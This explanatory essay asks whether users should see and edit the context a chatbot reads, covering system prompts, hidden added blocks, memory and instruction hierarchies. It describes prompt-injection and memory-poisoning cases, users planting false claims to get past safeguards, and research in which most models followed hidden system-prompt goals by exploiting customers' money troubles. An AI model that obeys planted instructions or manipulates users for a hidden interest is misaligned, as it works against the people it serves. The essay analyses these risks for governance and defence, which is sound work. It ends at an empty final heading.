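# Should users be able to inspect and edit the context a deployed AI model works from?

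## What a deployed model reads before it answers, and who controls it

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text. The model carries nothing over from one reply to the next, so before each reply the company that runs the product, called the platform here, assembles everything the model will read. This text is the context, and it includes the platform's own instructions, notes about the user, any material the software has looked up, and the conversation so far. Users can see part of the context and change less of it. People disagree about whether users should be able to see and change more, because a platform can use hidden text against its users, but users who can read or edit the context can use that access to get around the model's safeguards.

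### How the platform assembles the context

Training gives a model general knowledge, but no record it can look up of a particular person's chat last week. *Context windows*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares the context to "working memory", as distinct from the large body of text the model learned from. If a fact about the user is not in the context, the model cannot use it. Platforms measure context in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most current Claude models accept up to a million of them. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows.

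Programmers see this dependence most plainly. Their software sends requests to the model through an API, which Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes as stateless, meaning that the software must send the whole conversation again every time. The earlier messages, both the user's and the model's, make up the conversation history. When the user's own software sends them, they are called client-supplied history, and nothing guarantees that they are true. Anthropic tells developers that the earlier replies need not have come from Claude. Developers could also write the opening words of the model's next reply, which is called prefill. In Anthropic's example, the prefill is "The answer is (", and the model only has to add a letter.

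In consumer apps, by contrast, the platform stores the conversation on its servers, and the user can alter it only through the controls the app offers. Anthropic is testing a similar arrangement for its API. Storing the history on the server changes who can tamper with it, but the model still works from all of it.

In a hypothetical example, Dana has been asking a general-purpose chat assistant about a knee that hurts after running. She now types, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" The model reads about 16,000 tokens before answering.

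| Piece of the context | Tokens | Who wrote it | Can Dana see it? | Can Dana change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 4,000 | The platform | Only if the platform publishes it | No |
| Added blocks | 6,000 | The platform | Usually not | No, though switching a feature off may remove its block |
| Memory | 700 | The platform's software, from Dana's earlier chats and accounts | In full or as an overview, depending on the product | In part |
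| Conversation history | 1,800 | Dana (300) and the model (1,500) | Mostly | Only through the app's controls |
| New message | 20 | Dana | Yes | Yes, until she sends it |
| Two retrieved web pages | 3,500 | Strangers | Usually as links | No |

The system prompt comes before the user's messages and contains standing instructions from the platform or from a developer who builds on its model. The system prompt for Dana's assistant sets its tone, lists subjects to refuse and specifies when to recommend a doctor. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a real example, opens with product information, such as which model the user has selected and which apps it runs in.

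Added blocks are text that the platform inserts besides this core prompt, such as tool descriptions, rules for particular features and reminders. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the software developer Willison (2026) came across some by accident when Claude recited rules for ending a conversation that are not in its published prompt. When Willison asked where the rules came from, Claude described blocks that depend on which features are on, covering memory, past chats, web search and file creation. A model's account of its own context is second-hand evidence, but an unpublished block is the most likely source for rules recited in that much detail. The platform can also insert blocks partway through a conversation. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes reminders that stay in the context for only one turn.

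Memory is information about a user that the platform keeps from earlier conversations or connected accounts and feeds into later ones. Dana's might record that she takes lisinopril, runs three times a week and likes short answers. Itemised memory consists of separate entries that a person can read, change or delete one by one; Anthropic's *Release notes* for August 2026 describe Claude's memory this way. With summary memory, the system continually rewrites its notes and shows the user an overview. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a continually updated summary alongside an older list of saved items. It also lists connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, so Dana's assistant could know about her prescription even if she never typed it into a chat.

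The history the model reads can differ from the one on Dana's screen. The *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025), which publicly states how OpenAI's models should behave, acknowledges that ChatGPT shortens very long conversations and that the user may not know which parts the model can still see. The context can also contain more than the screen shows. For example, recent Claude models keep their reasoning from earlier turns in context by default.

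The model responds to Dana's new message with a search request instead of an answer. The software runs the search, appends two web pages to the context and calls the model again. The platform has now assembled two contexts for one question, and the second contains 3,500 tokens written by people Dana doesn't know.

Dana wrote about 320 of the 16,000 tokens, or 2 percent. Her case is invented, but the proportion is plausible. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* gives representative token counts for a session with Claude Code, the company's programming agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools). About 7,850 tokens load before the person types anything, including 4,200 for the system prompt, and none of them appear in the terminal. The person's request is 45 tokens. Later the agent hands some research to a second copy of the model, which has a separate context. The second copy reads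 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token summary.

Users can still control some of that invisible text. It includes 2,120 tokens from two instruction files that the user, or the user's team, can write and edit.

### Whose instructions prevail

Parts of a context can contradict one another, so developers train their models to rank them in what researchers call the instruction hierarchy. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), which tests how well models follow this hierarchy, distinguishes it from ordinary instruction-following because it concerns which instruction takes precedence when sources of different priority conflict. The application, not the model, labels each message with its source. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that an instruction's privilege depends on how much the system's designer trusts its source.

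OpenAI ranks instructions by authority in its October 2025 *Model Spec*. Root rules, mostly prohibitions, come first, and no message can override them. System instructions, which only OpenAI can supply, come next, followed by developers' instructions and then users'. Guidelines rank below these and are defaults that even an implicit request can override. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has in effect lifted the guideline against swearing. Tool output, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless a higher instruction grants it. The August 2026 revision did not change this order, according to the summary in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

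Developers may not see the full context either. A company that builds an assistant on OpenAI's model writes instructions that its customers may never see. OpenAI may also insert system messages that are hidden from the company. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) places the user's own custom instructions at the lowest level of this structure, beneath layers that the user cannot inspect or modify.

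An edit to memory carries less weight than the same edit to the system prompt would. In one of OpenAI's examples, a customer service assistant has no permission to give free shipping. The developer pastes in the customer's stored preferences, in quotation marks, and tells the model to use them only for style. The preferences include a thank-you at the end of each reply and any shipping discount the customer wants. The assistant should refuse free shipping but end its reply with a thank-you. If the customer had been able to edit the developer's instructions, the assistant would have given the discount. OpenAI also says that in its own consumer products, personalisation should never override a principle above the guideline level.

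The quotation marks in that example matter because, under OpenAI's rules, an instruction takes the authority of the message that contains it unless it is quoted or otherwise marked as untrusted. If a developer pasted memory entries into the instructions as plain text, a literal reading of those rules would give the user's words the developer's authority.

The order of precedence also applies mainly to instructions rather than facts. Dana's message mentions "my blood pressure tablets", and her saved memory supplies the drug's name. If that name is wrong, the model answers about the wrong drug, and no rule of precedence applies.

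Models learn the instruction hierarchy through training and do not always follow it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reviews tests from 2025 in which models' performance dropped sharply when instructions conflicted. Stating the order in the prompt helped little, and in one set of tests models responded more to social cues of authority than to the intended ranking. Models can also err in the other direction. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 may ignore a genuine system message that directly follows a tool result, because their training against planted instructions leads them to treat it as untrusted. Anthropic also trains Claude to resist instructions that appear to work against the user, even when they come from the operator of the product, so the higher-ranked instruction is not always meant to prevail.

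### Four powers over the context

People discussing "transparency" and "user control" tend to group together four powers that products offer separately: knowing that a piece of the context exists, reading it, correcting it, and rewriting it at will.

When Claude Code loads a rule file, it prints a one-line notice without the file's content, so the user learns only that the file was loaded. For Dana, the equivalent would be a note under the answer saying that the assistant had used her memory. To read the context, a user needs the text itself, and an overview is not enough. OpenAI states that ChatGPT's memory summary may omit details and that the list of sources beneath a reply may not show every factor that shaped it. A user who finds no mistake in the summary has therefore not checked everything the model may draw on.

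Correcting the context means replacing false or outdated information or having it removed, which can take several steps. In ChatGPT, the option "Don't mention this again" reduces later references to a fact but leaves the original source in place, and deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. If Dana's doctor changes her prescription, Dana may have to update several places before the old one is gone from the context.

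Rewriting at will is broader because it also lets a person change accurate text or add any new text, including falsehoods and commands. Developers have this power over client-supplied history. A platform could give Dana only the narrower power, for example by accepting a change of tablet but refusing a memory entry that reads as a command to the model.

A person can have one of these powers without the others. Anyone can read a published system prompt, for example, but readers cannot edit it. A user who tells a chatbot to remember something changes its memory, perhaps without seeing the stored entry.

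### Three dangers that pull against each other

Three parties can cause harm through the context. A platform can use hidden text to steer the user. A user can write a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A third party can harm the user by planting text where the model will read it. This is called prompt injection when the text contains hidden instructions, and memory poisoning when false or malicious entries are planted in the model's memory, where they affect later conversations. OpenAI gives the example of a user who pastes in an article on productivity without noticing that its last line is an instruction to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. OpenAI intends the assistant to summarise the article and ask whether the user meant that line.

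A control that reduces one of these dangers can increase another, as three variations on Dana's case show.

An added block might tell the assistant to favour a partner pharmacy's own brand of painkiller. OpenAI accepts a milder version of this, in which a shop's assistant steers customers towards the shop's products. But those customers know whose assistant they are using, while Dana has no warning of the pharmacy's influence. If the platform had to publish every block, she or a journalist could find the instruction. Other users could also read the exact wording of the health safeguards, including any exception for people who say they are clinicians, and learn what to claim. Neumann and colleagues count keeping users from identifying and circumventing safety mechanisms among the legitimate purposes of secrecy.

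Suppose the platform worries that users will wear down the model's safeguards over a long conversation. It could make jailbreaks harder by inserting a safety reminder at every turn that users can't read or delete. But the pharmacy's instruction could be inserted the same way, only when someone asks about painkillers, and anyone who read the standing system prompt would not see it.

In the last case, a web page that the search retrieved contains a hidden line telling AI assistants to remember that Dana tolerates only one brand of painkiller. The software stores this as a memory. If Dana can see and edit each stored memory, she can find the entry and delete it. Another user can use the same feature to add that he is a hospital pharmacist who needs no warnings. Under OpenAI's order of authority, such an entry cannot override a safety rule. But the claim that he is a pharmacist is a factual statement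 about the user, and a model that adapts its answers to the user may well act on it.

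## The arguments for openness and for secrecy

### The case for openness

The simplest argument for openness rests on consent. Hidden text changes the answers people get, and they can't agree to it or correct it without knowing it is there. If users have a right to do either, the platform has to show them the text. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, make this case for memory, which may contain wrong guesses about the user or private facts the user would rather keep out of the answers. Neumann and colleagues add that people who can't see the system prompt may attribute the company's choices to the model. If Dana's assistant keeps telling her to see a doctor, she may think the model is overcautious when it is following a rule the platform wrote.

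The best reply is that someone can read a text without knowing how it will affect the model. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, reviewed 287 papers on system prompts and similar standing instructions. Some of those papers warn that a model's behaviour is hard to predict even when anyone can read its instructions, and one describes users as "essentially operating blind". This reply is much stronger for the system prompt than for memory, since Dana needs no expertise to notice that her assistant has recorded the wrong tablet.

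Other advocates of openness argue from conflicts of interest. A company and its users sometimes want different things, and users who can't read the company's instructions to the model can't tell when an answer serves the company. They therefore need disclosure to protect themselves. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that chatbots have no fiduciary duty, the kind of loyalty a guardian owes a child, and so could put an advertiser ahead of the user without the user's knowledge. In *Make The Prompt Public*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project fears hidden advertising and political steering too subtle for users to pin down. It wrote this after Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The conservative America First Policy Institute, in *AI Transparency*, worries instead about left-wing bias,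 but it also says that companies can use system prompts to nudge political framing unseen.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested how readily models serve a hidden interest. They wrote 540 everyday scenarios with two options each and recorded which option each of 15 models recommended when it had no goal. They then put the other option into the system prompt as the goal of the business running the assistant. In one scenario, an airline customer says money is extremely tight and asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a goal, one model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. With the goal, it gave the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

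Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 of them used the customer's distress or money trouble to do it. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed it in at most 2.1 percent of replies, so a hidden goal does not always affect what the user is told. Across the nine open-source models, the share of replies pushing the chosen option rose from 13.9 percent to 54.1 percent. The experiment doesn't measure how many businesses give models such goals, but it supports the premise that users can't tell when a model has one. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o advised people while pursuing a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose at least fivefold, and they still rated the adviser as helpful.

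Outsiders could in principle catch this without reading the prompt. Detectors that Jiang and colleagues trained identified exploitative replies with 79 percent accuracy from the reply alone. It was harder to show that the business had set the goal, which matters for holding it responsible. When the prompt told the assistant to hide its goal, detectors trained only on undisguised goals scored 53 percent, where guessing would score 50. Training them on several styles of instruction raised the score to 84 percent, which is useful for screening but much weaker evidence than the instruction itself.

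A dishonest company could still steer its model after publishing a prompt, by running a different one or by building the bias in through training. AI Futures Project answers that ordinary corporate law covers lying about the prompt. Regulators, investors and journalists punish false statements more harshly than silence, and whistleblower protection would make the lie harder to keep up. It also asks companies to publish the specifications for how their models should behave, to address steering through training. Publishing the prompt would still leave out any text added separately. AI Futures Project mentions a suggestion that the South Africa instruction reached Grok through a peripheral tool, in which case a published prompt would not have revealed it.

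*Who Does Your AI Work For?* calls for disclosing the conflict of interest, removing it, or declining to serve the user, which is a narrower demand than publication. One sentence saying that a pharmacy pays for placement would give Dana most of what she needs without revealing any of the health safeguards.

The remaining argument for openness is that journalists, courts and regulators can hold a company to its own rules only if they can read them. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to make the largest developers publish a specification of each system's intended values and behaviour, so that consumers could compare products and courts could compare a defendant's practices with the rest of the industry's. Its best example is Meta, whose leaked internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta removed those passages only after journalists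 asked about them.

A company can reply that third-party auditors could read its rules in confidence and that everyone else can judge the product by how it behaves. AI Futures Project accepts part of this. It would let companies black out dangerous details, such as a list of bomb-making techniques the model must not mention, if they explain each redaction and outside experts confirm that the hidden passage contains nothing else. Confidential audits work less well for a parent choosing between two chatbots, who has to take the auditor's word.

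### Whether a published rule is a weaker rule

The main argument for secrecy is that written rules have gaps, which people can find faster if they know the wording. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) makes this argument about a model's instructions and filtering rules. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, draws on research into more than 170 AI assistants to argue that details about an assistant's tools and limits can turn a generic attack into a targeted one. Meiri's employer, Akamai, sells a product to detect probing for such details.

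OWASP, an organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, gives the strongest reply. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or as a security control. Attackers can work out many of the rules anyway by sending requests and studying the responses. One of its examples is a bank whose chatbot prompt states a daily transaction limit of $5,000. A leak would reveal the limit, but the flaw is that the bank relies on the chatbot to enforce it. If the payment system rejects larger transfers, reading the prompt doesn't help anyone exceed the limit. SC Media, in *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, reports that the 2026 edition extends the advice to "hidden context" in general, including tool descriptions and policy information, all of which developers should assume people can discover.

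This reply applies an older principle. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy stole its design. Claude Shannon later put it more bluntly, saying that designers should assume the enemy knows the system. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, ask what AI developers can learn from this tradition. They concede that hiding a well-built system can make an attacker's work harder, but they consider it a mistake to rely on hiding as the main protection.

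Under the principle, developers should build as though the prompt were public, but that alone is not a reason to publish it. Hall and colleagues base their case for publishing it on the further claim that outside scrutiny finds flaws sooner. They also cite security expert Bruce Schneier's caution that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix the flaws found.

The analogy fits in one important respect, because a system prompt is not like a password. A cipher's secret is its key, a short random string that the owner can replace if it is stolen. A system prompt is a long text in ordinary language that goes into every user's conversation, and a company that loses control of it can't replace it with random text that does the same job.

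The comparison with ciphers fails because a published prompt leaves nothing secret. A good cipher still has a secret key after its design is published, and cryptographers can estimate how much work it would take to break the cipher without that key. Nobody can prove that a model will follow its prompt. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) reports tests in which researchers added the sentence "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to models' prompts. Under adversarial prompts, the models still disclosed this less than 25 percent of the time, and often never. A rule that fails this often gives little protection whether or not anyone has read it, but publishing it could still help an attacker find its weak points.

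Hall and colleagues find another difference from computer security in Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good when people start aiming at it. They apply it to the measures developers use to train models and set guardrails, and they know of no good parallel in security research for a system that becomes less useful simply because its details are public. The exception for clinicians in Dana's health safeguards has the same weakness, because a claim to be a nurse is weaker evidence once everyone knows that making it works. Hall and colleagues also note a suggestion that biosecurity is a better comparison than computer security, because flaws in AI models are hard to repair after someone has published them.

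For hard limits, such as who may transfer money or open a file, OWASP is right and secrecy adds little. Rules that call for judgement are more difficult. OWASP recommends checking the model's output with a separate system, but a system that judges whether a medical answer is harmful will make mistakes too. The harm from publishing such rules depends on how much attackers learn from the text that they couldn't have found by trial and error.

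### Property, overload and editing

Companies also have a commercial argument for secrecy. They spend money on writing good prompts, which competitors could copy for free if they were published. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) warns that a stolen prompt can expose a company's strategies and internal procedures. But it also describes a continuing contest in which attackers find ways around each new defence against extraction. If determined rivals can get the text anyway, secrecy mainly keeps it from ordinary users. Hall and colleagues observe that industry raised the same objection to openness in computer security, and that its spread there does not seem to have crippled anyone.

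The commercial argument for secrecy is strongest for a small developer whose product is little more than a clever prompt on somebody else's model. A platform that owns its model gives away much less by publishing its prompt. *Prompt Obfuscation* proposes disguising the prompt so that a thief can't understand or reuse it. A platform that did this could publish its full prompt without the public learning anything from it.

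Another objection is that long prompts overload their readers. *ReaLLM*, a student project by HassanNejad, puts Anthropic's system prompt at more than 10,000 words and calls summarising it without overwhelming users a design problem in itself. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018), which draws on two user studies, found that people expected a system that explained itself step by step to perform better, but dropped that view after using it, possibly because the running explanations distracted them. The usual remedy is to show a simple account first and more detail on request.

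Overload is a good reason not to show every user the whole text, but it doesn't justify withholding the text from those who look for it. As Hall and colleagues point out, most people don't understand encryption but still benefit because experts can examine it. HassanNejad raises the harder problem that users can't verify that the short version is complete. Partial disclosure could then be worse than none, because a user who has read a harmless summary may stop asking questions.

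Some of the text in a context protects the user or somebody else, and anyone who can edit all of it can delete that protection, so a platform can't give every user that power. Feng and colleagues generally favour user control, but they accept that if users can write rules for an agent, the system has to detect and remove rules that would disable its safeguards. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, a loyal agent likewise turns down some of its user's requests.

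The argument has little force against letting users correct facts, since Dana endangers nobody by updating her prescription. False entries are harder to defend, such as that of the user who records that he is a hospital pharmacist. Saving the claim spares him from repeating it and may make it look more settled, but he could tell the same lie in an ordinary message.

### Positions in between

*Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a proposal by Chan from the research organisation GovAI, would have developers publish a specification of intended behaviour and evidence that their models adhere to it. Such a document is mostly for human readers, while a system prompt also contains operational details such as the list of available tools. For each behaviour in the specification, developers would report test results or explain why they had not tested it. They would also publish results from after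 release, describe serious violations and explain the processes meant to prevent them. The public would learn what a rule is for and how often the model follows it, without necessarily seeing the wording that an attacker would want.

Chan also suggests hardware-signed attestation to address the worry that companies could publish one prompt and run another. The machine running the model would produce a signed record that outsiders could check against the published prompt. Chan notes that this might slow the system down. Attestation would have to cover added blocks as well as the core prompt.

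Chan acknowledges that the proposal has limits. A list of the metrics that a developer monitors could help attackers evade its filters, and details of training may be too commercially sensitive to publish. Readers may not know how to interpret a 95 percent adherence score. Developers under pressure to score well might write vaguer specifications or omit the difficult parts. A company that had given its model a secret loyalty would be unlikely to list it, so the scheme is better at exposing rules that a model doesn't follow than rules that a company has hidden.

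Feng and colleagues would regulate AI agents through their user interfaces. They examined 22 agents and identified six interface features that regulators could require, including memory that users can inspect, change, delete and add to. There is a precedent in the law requiring marketing emails to have a one-click unsubscribe button, which obliges senders to build whatever makes the button work. Regulators could also stop companies from placing the memory controls deep in a settings menu, and outside evaluators could check that the controls work.

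Companies already have commercial reasons to offer many of these features, but Feng and colleagues want the law to stop them from dropping a feature when it becomes inconvenient. Feng and colleagues would start with the features that companies have least reason to offer, so legal protection for editable memory might have to wait. A rule about the interface would also cover only what the interface shows, and ChatGPT's memory summary, for example, may leave details out.

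*Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) warns regulators against accepting system prompts as evidence that a model is safe. They may be tempted to do so because prompts are easy to read and file. But a prompt shows what its developer intends, and the model may behave differently, so regulators could end up certifying only the developer's good intentions. A company could also write its prompt to please regulators while shaping the model's behaviour through training, or through code hidden in the prompt.

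*Prompt Governance?*, a review by the same researchers, finds mixed evidence on whether explicit instructions make models safer. Some studies found that stating values explicitly in the prompt reduced unsafe outputs, while others found that models stayed unsafe for some uses despite explicit safety instructions. A US executive order and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI nonetheless treat such instructions as a governance tool, which Neumann and colleagues say can give a "false sense of control". They would keep the documentation but add versions, reasons for each change, the names of those who approved it, and tests that developers repeat after every update.

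This objection weakens the case for treating prompts as proof of safety much more than the case for publishing them. Although a well-worded safety rule is weak evidence that a model is safe, an instruction to push vouchers on people who are short of money is strong evidence against the company that wrote it, even if the model ignores it.

### The facts in dispute

Most of these arguments depend on five factual claims. Each part of the context needs its own evidence. For example, a harmless system prompt shows nothing about what is in memory.

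| Factual claim | Who needs it to be true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden prompts contain instructions that work against users | Those who want disclosure because of conflicts of interest | Audits of real prompts that find few such instructions |
| Disclosure weakens safeguards | Those who would keep the wording of safety rules secret | Prompts that became public, by choice or through a leak, with no rise in successful jailbreaks |
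| Users want the controls and can use them | Those who argue from consent or want the law to require editable memory | Surveys that show little interest, or users who open the controls and misread what they find |
| Corrections take effect | The same people | Facts that go on shaping answers after the user has deleted them |
| Editing enables misuse | Those who would limit what users can rewrite | Tests in which an edited context gets no more out of a model than an ordinary message does |

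## What companies publish of their system prompts

Most large AI companies don't publish the system prompts of their chat products. Anthropic is the main exception, though its archive omits most of the blocks added to the core prompt. xAI, now operating as SpaceXAI, also has a public collection, but as of September 2026 it hadn't been updated for almost ten months. Some companies that keep their chat prompts private publish the prompts of their coding agents.

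### Six companies compared

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies, partly on how openly they disclose the system prompts of their most advanced models. The nonprofit defines full transparency as releasing the exact prompts in use, keeping version histories, and explaining how and why the company made its main design decisions. In evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, only Anthropic and xAI disclosed anything. The index lists the other seven, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, as having "No transparency on system prompts for the deployed models". Anthropic and xAI also stood out in the institute's July 2025 and Winter 2025 assessments.

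The table separates the parts of the context and includes changes up to September 2026. The institute does not assess Microsoft.

| Company | Core chat prompt | Tool descriptions | Other added blocks | Change history | Coding agent's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for Claude's web and mobile apps | No | Names of six reminders, without their text | Yes, dated versions for each model | No |
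| OpenAI | No | No | No | No | Yes, in Codex's open code |
| Google | No | No | No | No | Formerly, in Gemini CLI; its replacement is closed |
| Meta | No | No | No | No | No information |
| xAI | Yes, last updated November 2025 | No information | Text added for developers who use the API | Yes, but with gaps | Yes, in Grok Build's open code |
| Microsoft | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |

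The institute's verdict on OpenAI is right for ChatGPT but does not cover Codex, the company's coding agent. Willison (2025) noted in *openai/codex* that OpenAI had released Codex under an open licence with its main prompt in the code. A copy of a later release on Tech Dev Notes contains six prompt files, most of them for particular models. In April 2026 Willison quoted a line from the GPT-5.5 instructions that bans talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. Some of the text that the software adds to the prompt is also readable. For example, a feature that keeps Codex working towards a goal relies mainly on two prompt files, which the software inserts at the end of a turn.

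Anthropic publishes Claude's chat prompt but does not publish the code of Claude Code. Closed code does less to hide a coding agent's prompt, because the program runs on the user's computer and a skilled user can capture what it sends. Willison intercepted Claude Code's prompt this way in October 2025. The Future of Life Institute lists Mistral, a French company, as publishing no prompts for its deployed models, but Mistral keeps its coding agent's prompts in readable files that anyone can download.

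Google has become less open. When Gemini CLI, its earlier coding agent, came out, Willison reported that the core prompt was in a public source file. In May 2026 Google announced a closed-source replacement, Antigravity CLI. The old tool would stop serving most users on 18 June, except those with enterprise credentials or paid API keys (Vigliarolo, 2026, *Bye-bye, Gemini CLI; Google's gone and swapped you for a closed-source AI*).

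xAI began publishing its prompts after Grok's unprompted remarks about South Africa, which the company blamed on an unauthorised change. Its collection is broader than Anthropic's in one respect, because it includes text that xAI puts in front of developers' own instructions when they use Grok through the API. But SpaceXAI's list of repositories, as it stood in September 2026, gives 18 November 2025 as the date of the last update to the Grok prompts. The Future of Life Institute puts it in December. Either date leaves readers unable to assume that the text is current. That may be why Willison could write in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major lab publishing the prompts of its chat systems.

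SpaceXAI has been more forthcoming about its coding agent. *Grok Build is Now Open Source* (2026) invites developers to read how the program works "from context assembly to tool-call dispatch". The code was still receiving updates in September.

Meta has committed to publishing a specification of how it intends its models to behave, followed by test results on how well they follow it. The commitment resembles Chan's proposal and would not require Meta to release the system prompt. OpenAI already publishes such a specification, the *Model Spec*, which the Future of Life Institute credits under a separate indicator.

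There is little evidence of what Microsoft publishes. In July 2025 Willison reverse-engineered the system prompt of GitHub Spark, an app-building tool from a Microsoft subsidiary. That shows an outsider could obtain one prompt, but not what Microsoft publishes for Copilot, its main assistant.

### What Anthropic's archive contains

Anthropic released one Claude system prompt in March 2024, has published them regularly since August of that year, and has committed to logging changes. The Future of Life Institute counted prompts for six models in July 2025 and for 13 by June 2026. Each version is dated, and by September 2026 each model had its own page. The page for Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, shows its first prompt, dated 15 October 2025, and a second, dated 18 January 2026.

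Willison turned these pages into a public collection that shows the differences between versions. A daily automated job uses an OpenAI model to summarise the changes. He chose a competitor's model partly because he was concerned that Claude's system prompt might bias its summary.

Users can see from the archive when a company has briefed its model on a matter in which the company has a stake. A passage in the Claude Opus 5 prompt, which Willison (2026) quoted in August, concerns the US export controls that led Anthropic to suspend two of its models in June. Anthropic instructs Claude to confirm the suspension if asked, treat the controls like any other current political topic, and point to Anthropic's statement.

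But the archive covers only Claude's web and mobile apps, not Claude Code, Cowork (an agent for office work) or the API. Even for the apps, it leaves out the tool descriptions, which tell the model what each tool does and how to call it. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) lists 23 tools that Claude named when asked. Most have mundane names such as weather_fetch, but the descriptions of two, recommend_claude_apps and suggest_connectors, could well matter to someone who wants to know whether Claude promotes Anthropic's other products or particular outside services.

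Anthropic does disclose that it may add some text to Claude's conversations. Its *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), a Russian-language page with the prompt in English, lists the names of six reminders or warnings that Anthropic may send to Claude "when a classifier fires or another condition is met", including cyber_warning, ethics_reminder and long_conversation_reminder. A classifier is a program that looks for particular kinds of content. Anthropic explains only long_conversation_reminder, which it appends to the user's message to help Claude keep to its instructions in a long chat. The page doesn't include the wording of any of the six or define what triggers them. Anthropic promises that the reminders will never loosen Claude's restrictions, but readers can't check this without the text.

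The same page includes long, specific child-safety rules. One tells Claude to state the principle behind a refusal without revealing which cues triggered it or where the limit is, because explaining the boundary "teaches how to reframe around it". Anthropic evidently considers these rules safe to publish, but treats feedback on a particular refused request as useful to an attacker. This is some evidence that not all safety wording must stay secret. It is weaker evidence about the reminders, since Anthropic may have put its most sensitive wording there.

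### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1

Anthropic published the prompt for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Willison compared the two published prompts. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, by the blogger Breunig (2026), is based on a fuller version of the new prompt that someone had extracted and posted online. The two analyses show how much readers can learn from a prompt's version history and where it can mislead them.

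The largest change Willison found was a new section on copyright. Claude must not reproduce song lyrics, poems or passages from books, except for songs and poems first published before 1929, and must not draw well-known characters. In one of Anthropic's examples, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude recognises Sonic, declines, and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison typed in the same request and got an axolotl in almost the same words, which is good evidence that Claude was reading the published text. A parent who gets this refusal can learn from the archive that Claude is following a company rule.

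The prompt doesn't give a reason for the rule, so its purpose is harder to establish. Willison noticed that the section appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic over song lyrics, and doubted that this was a coincidence. The timing makes his inference reasonable.

A deletion is more troubling for users. Fable 5's prompt told Claude not to foster over-reliance on itself, and never to thank people merely for reaching out, ask them to keep talking or express a wish that they would. Fable 5.1's prompt omits that passage. Breunig suggests that, at best, Anthropic removed it because it made Claude end conversations abruptly and, at worst, because it reduced use of the product. An outsider cannot tell from the prompts whether Anthropic was protecting its users or its revenue. Training may now produce the old behaviour without the instruction.

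A company can remove a line from a system prompt without changing its policy. Anthropic's prompt for Opus 4.6 banned the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", but its prompt for Opus 4.7 didn't. Willison presumed this was because the newer model no longer overused them. The ban was also missing from Fable 5's prompt but is in Fable 5.1's. Breunig guesses that Anthropic either couldn't train the habit out or noticed it too late. The ban probably came and went because the models' use of these words changed, not because Anthropic's preference did.

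Text can also move to a part of the context that Anthropic doesn't publish. Fable 5's core prompt allowed Claude to end a conversation with an abusive user after a single warning. The new core prompt has no such procedure, and the automated summary in Willison's collection reported that Anthropic had replaced it. But Fable 5.1 could recite detailed rules for ending chats. By its account, Claude should try to redirect an abusive user several times before giving a clear warning, and can end a chat at the user's own request after confirming that this is permanent. If that account is right, Anthropic rewrote the procedure and moved it into an added block, but readers of the archive could see only that it was gone from the core prompt.

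Breunig's comparison includes two more changes outside the published core prompt. One is to the list of financial details that Claude should treat as sensitive. The short earlier list included income, debts, balances and credit scores. The new one adds invoices for a person's own work and the amount saved towards a goal. Under the new text, rent, mortgage and loan payments, and the name of a person's bank, don't count as financial details and "are storable". Anthropic's archive doesn't include this text, though people deciding what to tell Claude about their money would have good reason to read it.

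The other change concerns web search. Anthropic used to suggest one tool call for a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research. It now instructs Claude to use as many as it needs to answer well, and no more. Breunig suspects that newer models had been following the numbers too literally. Outsiders can see that Anthropic removed the numbers, but they would have to test both versions to find out whether Claude now searches more or less.

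An extracted prompt can contain errors, and Anthropic has not vouched for this one. But it matches the official page where the two can be compared. The sentences about "genuinely" and "honestly" that Breunig quotes are the same as those Willison took from that page. This makes the text of the unpublished blocks more credible but doesn't prove that it is complete.

### Checking the published text against the one in use

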